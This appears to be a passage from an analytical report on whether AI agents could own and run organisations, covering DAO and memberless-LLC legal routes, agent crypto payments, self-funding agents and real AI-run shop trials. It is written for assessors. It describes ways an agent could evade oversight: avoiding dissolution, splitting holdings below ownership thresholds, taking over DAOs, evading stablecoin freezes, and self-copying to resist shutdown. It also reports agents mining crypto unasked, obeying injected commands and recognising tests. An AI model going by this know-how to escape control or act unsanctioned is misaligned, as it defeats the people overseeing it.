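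Wyoming's statute requires little human involvement. Someone must file the articles of organisation, put "DAO", "LAO" or "DAO LLC" in the name, identify the smart contracts the business uses, and appoint a registered agent in the state to receive legal papers. The original text let founders choose management by members or by algorithm, but allowed algorithmic management only if the smart contracts could be updated. A 2022 amendment removed the purely algorithmic option. Members now manage the organisation, either alone or together with the smart contracts, and all smart contracts must still be upgradeable.

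Human or corporate members are legally in charge of a Wyoming DAO, but the statute does not require them to read anything or vote. The statute provides for dissolving a DAO that has approved no proposals and taken no action for a year, though an AI agent could avoid this by making one routine payment. The rule that a DAO's smart contracts must be upgradeable is more useful to an assessor, because somebody must have the power to upgrade them, and whoever has it can probably override the agent.

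It is also unclear how well a law written for smart contracts fits an AI agent. A language model on a rented server is not a smart contract, although a programmer can write a smart contract that carries out the model's instructions. Reyes notes that most DAOs run on very passive smart contracts that are far from being AI, and legislators in 2021 presumably had those in mind.

Other states have passed similar laws. According to Reyes, Tennessee confirmed in 2022 that organisations operated solely by smart contracts could register. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* also lists Utah among the states that limit liability for DAOs. Tennessee's law allows "a person" to form such an organisation by having at least one member sign and deliver the articles. The state's general definitions of "person" include companies, so one registered organisation could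 apparently create another.

Wyoming added a second legal form in 2024, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association. It needs at least 100 members who have agreed, in writing or through their conduct, to pursue a common nonprofit purpose. It can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name, and members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. It can run a profitable business if it spends the profits on its purpose, and it can pay people reasonable amounts for their work, but it cannot pay dividends. Token holders in Uniswap, the trading service, voted to adopt the form in 2025.

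Founders can create one of these associations without filing anything, so no register could give a complete count of them, and an assessor may find it hard even to confirm that a particular one exists. A hundred blockchain addresses may not belong to a hundred different members, and members can apparently be companies as well as people. The hundred-member requirement would still make it harder for an AI agent to act alone, because it would need a hundred legal persons to join. An agent that takes over an established DAO would already have those members.

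The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that registers many foreign ships and companies, passed a DAO law in 2022. A DAO can register there as a for-profit or nonprofit LLC if it appoints a local registered agent and identifies its significant owners, including anyone with a quarter or more of the governance rights. This requirement is harder for an AI-run DAO to meet than anything in Wyoming's statutes. If an AI agent votes 60% of the tokens, someone must decide whom to name as their owner, and a false answer gives the authorities a reason to act. The agent could spread its tokens among many addresses to keep each one below the threshold, but the rule applies to the owner, however many addresses hold the tokens.

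Registering a DAO in one place does not guarantee that it will be accepted in another. Most countries recognise foreign companies, but they may require a local registration or the names of the company's ultimate owners, and many screen foreign purchases of infrastructure. Land registry staff in Rotterdam or Nairobi have probably never dealt with a DAO LLC, so it would usually be quicker to buy a building through an ordinary subsidiary with a local director.

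### Leaving a company without members

*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a widget maker called Personless Corporation buys back all its shares, dismisses its staff and leaves management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that the company's legal position would hardly change, since it could still enforce its contracts and would still have to perform them.

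Bayern looked for a way to let software own property and make contracts under existing statutes. He began with a 2014 article on software that owns bitcoin, and concluded that an LLC would work better than a corporation. The model statute that many US states follow for corporations requires shares with voting rights, and a shareholder must be a person. LLC law leaves far more to the operating agreement. His method has four steps.

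1. A woman forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides. The agreement might provide, for example, that an instruction signed with a certain private key counts as the company's decision.
3. She transfers the software to the company, along with whatever money it will need.
4. She resigns, leaving the company with property, a set of binding rules and no members.

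The LLC is already a legal person, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's decisions without making the software a legal person. Bayern's central claim is that an enforceable agreement can refer to the result of any process, such as a vote, the price of wheat or the output of a program.

The last step is the weakest, because under the model LLC statute a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answers that the rule varies by state. New York's version, for example, lets the operating agreement set a different period. A founder needs only one favourable state, because American courts generally decide questions about a company's membership under the law of the state where it was formed, even when it does business elsewhere.

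Bayern also offers a way around the rule. The founder creates two LLCs with identical agreements, makes each a member of the other, and then resigns from both. Each company still has a member, so the 90-day period never starts. Corporations cannot easily do this, because the model statute denies votes to shares that a company holds in its own parent. Bayern found no similar restriction for LLCs.

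Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, argued in 2018 that courts would not read LLC statutes as permitting companies with no members. Bayern replied in a 2019 essay, *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, that this underestimates how flexible modern company statutes are. He had earlier given the example of a wealthy family's LLC in New York that loses its last member. Its employees would keep working while the LLC followed its operating agreement's procedure for finding new members, and he suspected that few people would object. The example doesn't fully support his case, because a temporary lack of members is easier to accept than a permanent one designed to avoid having owners.

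Another objection, that software is only a tool, is compatible with Bayern's scheme, in which the company uses the software and is therefore bound by the results. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law that Bayern quotes, concludes that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent and is an instrument of whoever uses it. Bayern can accept this because his scheme does not require anyone to treat the program as a legal agent.

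A state can also dissolve an LLC that fails to pay its fees, but an AI agent could easily keep paying them. Courts can dissolve LLCs too, but under the model statute they act when a member applies, and a company with no members has nobody to apply. If two LLCs own each other, the only possible applicant is the other company, which follows the same software.

The method appears never to have been tested in court, and its failure would matter less than the attention it has received might suggest. Bayern points out that an LLC can have several members who together have no real power. A founder can therefore skip the risky last step and remain a member, sign an agreement that gives her no say over the business, and then ignore the business. The company satisfies the 90-day rule, and the agent still decides everything. An assessor who finds a human member on the register has to read the operating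 agreement to learn whether that member has any power.

John Nay and the law professor Daniel Gervais took up the idea in a 2023 article in *Science*. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, they argued that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run by an AI. Their claim is more modest than Bayern's, because such a company can still have members. Nay now runs the AI compliance company Norm Ai, which, according to the same report, is building the framework for Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company, so he has a commercial interest in how the law develops.

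It is also easier for an AI agent to run a company than to found one. In mid-2025 Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent could be used to raise money or buy companies. Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reported that she thought an agent probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's procedures. Her remark was informal and not a ruling, but her office registers Delaware's companies.

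The human steps in forming a company are a small obstacle for an agent with money. It needs one person to sign the papers once, and that person may believe she is doing routine work for a client. An agent that already runs a company may not need her if the law lets one company form another. An agent could also avoid formation by buying an existing company, although the seller and a bank might both ask who the buyer is.

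### Whom the software binds

An organisation with a legal wrapper still needs its agent's promises to be legally binding, and in the United States they generally are. Nearly every state has adopted a uniform law under which two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. The contract is between the parties that used the programs. If Quayside Ltd's agent orders 500 servers, Quayside Ltd owes the money even if its shareholder didn't know about the order.

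A dispute in Singapore shows how strictly courts can apply this. In 2017 a trading firm's program sold ether on the exchange Quoine at about 250 times the market price, after a fault on the exchange had removed the normal prices. Quoine reversed the trades, and Singapore's highest court held in 2020 that this broke its contract. The program had run exactly as written, so the majority asked what the programmer knew when he wrote it, and found no sign that he was trying to exploit a mistake. That approach will be harder to follow with an AI agent, whose developer may not know what terms it will agree to.

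*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) dealt with a less predictable program. A passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after his trip, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026) and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees.

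The passenger won because the airline had carelessly misled him, not because the chatbot had made a contract, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. But its reasoning extends easily to agents, since a business that cannot disown its chatbot's statements will have trouble disowning its agent's orders. Blycha and colleagues go further on negligence, arguing that a business cannot escape liability by claiming that its agent behaved unpredictably, since such behaviour is a foreseeable risk of using an agent.

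All of this depends on somebody having deployed the software. When the agent works for a registered company, that company is bound. When it works for a DAO without a legal wrapper, the other side may have to prove that a partnership exists and then find a partner with money. Blycha and colleagues warn that current technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but do not establish who is legally responsible for it. A port that leases a crane to an AI agent should therefore require the contract to name a legal person, and check that this person has enough assets or insurance to pay for a damaged crane.

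The table covers cases where nobody has committed fraud or given a personal guarantee. Either can make an individual liable under any of these routes, and courts can set limited liability aside when owners abuse it.

| Route | What it permits | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| DAO with no legal wrapper | Holding tokens; owning other property as a partnership, if registries and lenders accept it | The DAO's treasury, then its partners, each for the whole debt |
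| Wyoming DAO LLC | Owning property, contracting and suing in its own name, with smart contracts sharing in management | The company |
| Wyoming nonprofit association | The same, with at least 100 members and no dividends | The association |
| Marshall Islands DAO LLC | The same, for profit or not, after naming significant owners | The company |
| Ordinary LLC with a passive member | Everything an ordinary company can do, with an AI agent making the decisions | The company |
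| LLC with no members, or two that own each other | In theory, the same with no human owner | The company; possibly the founder, if a court rejects the arrangement |

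## Tracing how it holds, receives and spends money

The third condition is that the organisation gets money and can spend it on things in the physical world. A registered company can open a bank account for its agent to use, but an agent with a blockchain address can hold and spend money without a bank. Earning it is much harder. On x402, the most widely used payment system built for AI agents, payments that looked most like the work of agents totalled only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. DAO treasuries are far larger, but much of their stated value is in tokens the DAOs issued themselves.

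### One payment from wallet to supplier

Suppose Quayside's agent needs the current wholesale price of electricity, and a data supplier charges two cents for it. The agent pays in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to exchange it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The supplier accepts x402, a standard that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025 to make payment part of an ordinary web request. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence, which for Quayside would run as follows.

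1. The DAO's treasury sends USDC to the agent's wallet, a blockchain account whose private key the agent's software can use.
2. The agent asks the supplier's server for the electricity price.
3. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms: two cents in USDC, to a particular address.
4. The agent signs an authorisation for that payment and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
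5. A facilitator, a service that relays x402 payments, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
6. The USDC smart contract moves the two cents, and the server sends the price.

No person approves the purchase, and none of these steps needs a bank. Banks and identity checks come in before the first step and after the last. Somebody probably bought the USDC on an exchange that asked for identification, and the supplier will need an exchange if it wants dollars to pay its staff. If the supplier instead spends the USDC on other services that accept it, the money can circulate for a long time without reaching a bank. An agent using ordinary finance would have to begin with the checks, which Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, lists as account opening, identity and money-laundering screening, and decisions about who is liable.

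Price is the other reason to avoid cards. Card processors typically charge at least 30 cents a transaction (Xu, 2026, *The Agent Economy*), fifteen times the price of Quayside's data. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, web engineers set aside code 402 in 1997 for small payments like these, but fixed card fees made them uneconomic and websites turned to advertising. Stripe and Tempo have built a rival to x402 that lets an agent authorise a spending limit once and then make tiny payments without a separate blockchain transaction for each. Dune, which sells blockchain data, uses the rival system to charge agents five cents a credit without requiring an account.

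Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a seller verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase, whether the agent pays by card or stablecoin. If the shareholder of Quayside Ltd tells the agent to spend up to $500 on cables, AP2 could help the seller confirm that instruction. The protocol fits an AI-run DAO less well, because there may be no user behind the purchase. A legal wrapper could formally serve as the user, but the agent would then in effect be authorising itself.

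These systems are much better suited to buying data and computing time than servers or buildings, whose sellers will usually want a contract with a legal person. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), concludes that the industry has shown that blockchain payments are feasible for small digital purchases, but has yet to show with numbers that they work better than centralised alternatives.

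### How much agents really spend

By the third quarter of 2026, software had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase helped to start, according to the analytics firm Chainalysis (cited in Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. About 90% of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. The firm took this as a sign that developers were paying for continuing work rather than one-off experiments.

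The number of payments is a poor measure of trade. The facilitator pays the network fee, so an operator can send the same money around its own wallets millions of times at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed group of wallets. Another 64% stayed within a linked group, such as one where a single address had funded all the payers. Only 15% reached anyone outside. In one group, called lnpay, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98% of what it received to the funder. Regular deposits, which Chainalysis saw as a good sign, would also appear in a group like this.

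A company that manages wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account, so linked payments are not necessarily fake. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range. At least $187,861 reached a service they could name from a public catalogue, and at most $20.3 million was not provably circular.

A payment for a real service may still come from a simple script. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) analysed $52.7 million of x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Much of the trade in late 2025 was speculation, including the creation of joke tokens. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining total looked like the work of agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. The lower figure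 counts only payers that made varied purchases over several months and had either registered as agents or paid more than one seller. An agent that buys the same thing at the same price every day would fail both tests, so the real share may be higher.

Other firms' totals depend on which payments they exclude. Visa and the data firm Artemis counted $15.0 million in 109.6 million x402 payments by 21 April 2026, after removing the tests and circular trades they could identify. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites $73 million from May 2025 to April 2026, or about $6 million a month. Quayside's agent, with its invented allowance of $50,000 a week, would still spend more than all the agents that passed Hodge's stricter test combined. None of these counts includes agents that pay by card or through their owners' cloud accounts, so they are a better guide to what agents spend without banks than to their total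 spending.

### What a treasury can buy

DAO treasuries hold $26 billion to $28 billion in 2026, according to Streamflow, a company that sells payment software to DAOs. That total deserves little weight, partly because of its source and partly because a treasury may be able to spend far less than its stated value. Keyrock, a crypto trading firm, examined the treasuries of 25 blockchain projects and found that the projects' own governance tokens made up about 80% of the combined value. If the same share applied to all DAOs, which is only a guess, Streamflow's total would include a little over $5 billion of other assets.

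A DAO's own tokens are closer to a company's unissued shares than to its savings. The DAO can spend them only if someone wants to buy them, and a large sale lowers the price of the rest. Pahari and colleagues argue that tokens in a treasury should carry neither votes nor a right to money, though they found one DAO whose treasury tokens had been registered to vote. An AI agent that controlled a treasury with voting tokens could use them to strengthen its hold on the DAO, even if nobody would buy them.

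Cardano, a blockchain with a collectively owned treasury, held about 1.47 billion of its own ADA tokens in July 2026, which *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) values at about $235 million, or 16 cents each. Anyone who wants some of this money must lock up a deposit of 100,000 ADA (about $16,000) and win 67% support from voters' representatives and approval from a separate committee. A recipient who needs to pay an electrician will probably have to sell the ADA first.

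To find out what a treasury could spend next month, an assessor can list stablecoins first, then widely traded assets such as bitcoin and ether at a discount. She should leave out the DAO's own tokens and anything it has already pledged or locked up. A DAO that advertises a $20 million treasury could have less money available than Quayside, whose $4 million is all in stablecoins.

### Where the money comes from

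Token sales have raised the largest sums quickly, as when Andreessen Horowitz spent $70 million on Lido tokens, and they require no product or trading record. A DAO may be able to create more tokens whenever it likes, since Pahari and colleagues found no cap on the total at 30 of 48 DAOs. But each sale dilutes existing holders' stakes, and buyers are scarcest when prices are falling. Keyrock warns that treasuries full of governance tokens grow in good markets and collapse in bad ones. An AI-run DAO that depends on token sales is therefore likely to run out of money at the same time as its competitors.

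Fees from customers are steadier and can be very large. Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange founded four years ago, took an average of $1.67 million a day in trading fees in June 2026, or about $610 million a year at that rate (Tunguz, 2026, *Crypto is the quietest part of the VC market*). That income could pay for a lot of infrastructure, but people built the exchange, and its fees depend on people continuing to trade. A new agent selling small services has a much harder start. Ling and colleagues found 624 catalogued sellers on Base that had ever received a payment. The median seller had received $3.96 in its lifetime, and only 97 had received at least $100.

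A treasury can also earn income from its savings, for instance by lending them out. The median treasury in Keyrock's study had 7% of its assets earning income. Keyrock calculates that the 25 projects could raise their combined income from $6.6 million to $84.7 million a year by increasing the income-earning share of their assets from 8.2% to 30%. Income would grow almost thirteenfold while the share invested grew less than fourfold, so the forecast must also depend on other assumptions, such as better returns.

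Trading income has no obvious upper limit, but it is the least reliable of these sources because agents can lose money faster than people can intervene. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to send someone $100 worth of a cryptocurrency but sent $450,000 worth. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 in ether after the attacker inserted commands into its system. A person could have made either mistake, but neither agent had a bank that could cancel the payment.

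Loans generally go to organisations that already have money. A blockchain lender cannot take an anonymous borrower to court, so it usually requires collateral worth more than the loan. If Quayside deposits $1 million of ether and the lender allows 70%, it can borrow $700,000, and the lending contract will sell the ether if its price falls too far. Assets from outside crypto rarely serve as collateral. In *Tokenized RWAs Are Two Markets, Not One*, Armani (2026) counted $27.5 billion of blockchain tokens representing assets such as government bonds in May 2026, only $1.7 billion of which was used in blockchain lending and similar services. Xu proposes that agents without assets borrow against "reputation capital", a public score of their past work that would fall if they defaulted. That seems a weak guarantee, because an agent can default once on a large loan and return under a new address.

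An agent that won control of an established DAO through delegated votes would not need to raise this money itself. This is a more plausible way to get large sums than saving the proceeds of two-cent sales.

### Truth Terminal

Gifts are small and unpredictable, but one led to the best-known case of an AI-linked account holding a lot of money. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, built Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on the social network X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year an anonymous outsider created a joke token called GOAT, and the chatbot's wallet received some. Marino and Juels report that the chatbot promoted the token and that its holding rose in value to more than $1 million.

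People were in charge at almost every stage. Ayrey reportedly approved the chatbot's posts and controlled its wallet, which puts the chatbot at about grade 2 on the scale from adviser to sole charge. People also created the token, gave it away and bid up its price. The chatbot contributed the jokes and the publicity, which speculators valued highly then. The $1 million was a market value rather than cash, and selling a large holding of a joke token can destroy much of its value. The case is good evidence that an AI's fame can attract money, but it doesn't show that an AI can manage a large sum without help.

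### When an agent pays its own way

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can get and spend the resources it needs to keep operating, without continuing human participation. The system must work without real-time supervision, pay for itself without a fixed human sponsor, be able to move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and be able to change its methods when circumstances change. Having a wallet does not by itself meet these conditions. Qu and colleagues regard Truth Terminal as a partial case and note that most such projects depend on a single source of income, typically joke tokens.

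The condition about money has a simple test. Over a chosen period, such as a month, expected income must at least equal operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

An agent is self-funding if its income (R) covers five costs: running the AI model (inference), outside tools, cloud computing, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures and retries. It still depends on whoever hosts it, so being self-funding does not make it self-sovereign.

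Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, according to its maker. Running that model continuously for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the blogging agent's earnings for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, and one good week doesn't establish a steady income, but they suggest that the margin can be thin. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which agents completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects, but that result is now too old to be strong evidence of what agents can earn.

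Plumbline, a hypothetical agent, sells security checks on software for 50 cents each. Its budget depends mainly on how many it can sell in a 30-day month.

| Monthly item | 2,000 checks | 4,000 checks | 6,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at $0.50 a check | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Keeping the agent running at $1 an hour | $720 | $720 | $720 |
| AI model use at $0.20 a check | $400 | $800 | $1,200 |
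| Outside tools at $0.05 a check | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Cloud hosting | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Payment fees at $0.01 a check | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| Failures and retries at $0.04 a check | $80 | $160 | $240 |
| Surplus or loss | −$400 | $0 | $400 |

Each check brings in 20 cents more than it costs, and Plumbline has fixed costs of $800 a month, so it breaks even at 4,000 checks a month. If a competitor forces the price down to 40 cents, the margin halves and Plumbline needs 8,000. If the cost of AI halves and nothing else changes, it needs only about 1,470, but its competitors would also benefit and would probably cut their prices. Plumbline also needs savings. With $1,200 in its wallet, it could survive three months at 2,000 checks a month.

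Plumbline needs $2,000 a month in revenue to break even, while most of the paid sellers that Ling and colleagues found had earned less than $10 in total. This does not prove that Plumbline would fail, because agents can sell through other channels. But an agent that covers its costs may still have very little money. With a surplus of $400 a month, Plumbline would need almost 42 years to save the $200,000 that Quayside spent on servers.

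An assessor should check that all the agent's costs are counted, because a founder who quietly pays for hosting can make a loss-making agent look self-sufficient. The assessor should also ask who gets the surplus. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which an agent keeps all its income, shares a wallet with its developer, or passes on part of its savings as a kind of tax. They expect developers, who want to be paid, to prefer the last two at first. A developer who shares the wallet can also withdraw the money to stop the agent from growing.

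### Where others can watch or freeze it

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency gives AI agents new ways to do harm that ordinary money does not. A bank can stop or reverse a payment and identify the customer, but normally nobody has those powers on a blockchain. A smart contract also pays automatically, so a supplier can deal with an agent without trusting it or knowing that it is an agent. AI agents make mistakes, may pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and can work in large numbers. Money helps with almost any goal, so agents may seek it without being told to. Marino and Juels cite a case in which Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had, without being asked, opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency.

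They call the three resulting dangers autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. In their example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings however it likes, and it sets up a pyramid scheme in a smart contract. Victims cannot reverse their payments, investigators struggle to trace the scheme to the agent, and the contract may keep taking money after someone has switched the agent off. If an agent offers a bounty for a crime, a smart contract can guarantee payment to a stranger who commits it.

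Critics could reply that criminals already do all this and that the agent is only a new operator. Marino and Juels answer that agents add scale and tend to go wrong on their own. That is a fair reason to worry about more harm, but a less convincing reason to call it a new kind of harm. They also accept that blockchains have weak points where people can intervene, and propose spending limits, human signatures on large payments and emergency switches in smart contracts.

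The stablecoin issuer is the most important weak point. Circle can block an address from moving USDC, including the address of a DAO's treasury contract, which no bank can freeze. According to Hodge, 99.6% of the money sent through x402 was in USDC, so one company could stop most of today's agent payments. Ordinary authorities can also easily reach stablecoin issuers, because they hold US Treasury bills, worth $165 billion according to Tunguz. An agent that expects a freeze can exchange its USDC for ether or bitcoin, which have no issuer, but their prices fluctuate and fewer suppliers may accept them.

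Exchanges and companies that keep private keys for customers can watch and freeze money when it enters or leaves ordinary finance. The law concentrates on these firms. American guidance from 2013, which Allen and colleagues cite, treats exchanges and issuers of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only spend it. An agent can try to avoid these controls by finding an exchange with lax checks or sending its money through a mixing service. Facilitators could also refuse to relay payments, and the largest handled 64% of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base. But an agent with some ether could pay the network fee and send the money itself.

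Anyone can see each payment on the public record, but not whether an agent sent it or who owns that agent, which makes monitoring harder than it appears. Hodge notes that agent payments are too small to trigger most value-based alarms and so numerous that they overwhelm count-based ones. Few owners have entered their agents in the voluntary public registries, and nobody verifies the entries.

A company with an ordinary bank account is easier to watch, since the bank knows its directors and can block its payments. An agent's cloud computing may be even easier to cut off, because the agent needs it every hour and a normal provider bills a named customer. If the card on the account fails or the provider closes the account, Plumbline stops even with money in its wallet. Some services, including OpenRouter according to Qu and colleagues, now accept cryptocurrency for AI models and computing. An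 assessor should ask whether the agent has a second supplier that accepts cryptocurrency, and whether it has ever successfully moved its work there.

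## Testing whether an AI can run a business

The fourth condition is that the organisation runs its business competently for long enough to survive bad luck, fraud and competitors. By late 2026, AI agents could run an office vending machine at a profit, and in a simulation the best of them turned $500 into about $15,000 over a year. They had not run a real shop, a café or a newly founded company at a profit, even with a good deal of human help.

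Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, ran or helped to run most of the trials, so the evidence is less varied than one might expect from the number of trials. In September 2026 the company announced that it would open Pion, its platform for AI-managed businesses, to outsiders, which gives it a reason to present AI managers as nearly ready. But it has also published many results that show them performing badly. None of the figures below comes from audited accounts.

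### Project Vend

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop for about a month in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, its developer. The shop had a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy, while people did the physical work. It lost money. Employees goaded it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold for about $15 online.

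For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer Claude models, gave the shopkeeper agent better records of its costs and added a second agent as its chief executive. Requiring the shopkeeper to look up an item's price and delivery time before quoting either helped a lot. The chief executive helped less, because it was meant to prevent overly generous treatment of customers but usually approved it.

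The Wall Street Journal hosted another trial in its newsroom, again with one agent as shopkeeper and one as chief executive. The agents started with $1,000. According to Futurism, they ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven similar machines that the company was running elsewhere, in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs to restock or place orders. The machines made no meaningful profit, although people intervened regularly. At the end of 2025, the best models could run them profitably, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs. This is a real advance, but an office vending machine is an unusually forgiving business, because its customers are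 in the building every day and other people refill it.

### A simulated year of vending machines

*Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of Andon Labs' simulation. An agent starts with $500 and one vending machine on a San Francisco street. It searches for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to change the deal, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent runs the business without help for one simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and its score is the bank balance at the end.

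The table combines that leaderboard with the results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each score is an average of five or six runs.

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
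| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |

Small gaps in the table mean little, since the leaderboard lists a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5. All eight models multiplied their starting money at least tenfold, but a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times the best score, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited by the research group Epoch AI.

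The newest models do not always rank highest. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available in November 2026, ranked only 12th. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes this to Fable recognising the test and remembering a paper about how it worked. When a supplier closed, Fable assumed it was a trap, and it treated a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its low rank may therefore understate how well it would trade with real suppliers. Good conduct in a simulation is also harder to trust, because an agent that believes it is being watched may behave better than it otherwise would.

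Another simulation, *CEO-BENCH* (2026), gives the agent a fictional company and $1 million. The agent writes programs to handle pricing, marketing and budgets, and must work out how the company is doing from messy business data. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended with more than $1 million, and every model did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules. The GPT-6 models came later and might do better, but the comparison is useful for anybody offered an AI manager, because the realistic alternative is often ordinary software rather than a human executive.

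### Andon Market

Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026 with Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models, as its manager. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and gave Luna a budget of $100,000.

Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also chose the stock, with strange results. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that a New York Times reporter who visited that month found two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms, many candles and no price tags. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* adds that Luna made mistakes with employees' schedules. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders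 thought unlikely.

The founders were right. Accounting Today put the early loss at about $13,000. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses, and rent takes half of that. The shop was still losing money in September, according to technews. More recent accounts are hard to find. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published in December, shows an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21 on Luna's screen. If that is the remaining balance, almost three quarters of the budget has gone, but it could equally be a sales total.

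Luna's best-known decision was to recommend dismissing a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. After somebody reminded it, Luna issued repeated warnings before making the recommendation. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

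Andon Labs does much of what keeps the shop open. According to Fortune (2026), it is the tenant and the staff's legal employer, and it guarantees their pay. It also maintains the payment, payroll and other back-office systems that Luna uses, according to Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*. Luna is therefore at most grade 4, a limited manager, on the scale from adviser to sole charge. An AI-run DAO would have to find its own landlord and employer, and it might not find ones willing to absorb months of losses for research.

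The company's café in Stockholm had a similar experience under an agent called Mona. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. In May the trade publication PYMNTS described the café's first two weeks under the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). But the café then lost $6,000 under Google's Gemini model before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, and the café was still losing money in September. Many early visitors to an AI-run café come out of curiosity, so early sales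 are a poor guide to the next year.

### Starting a company from nothing

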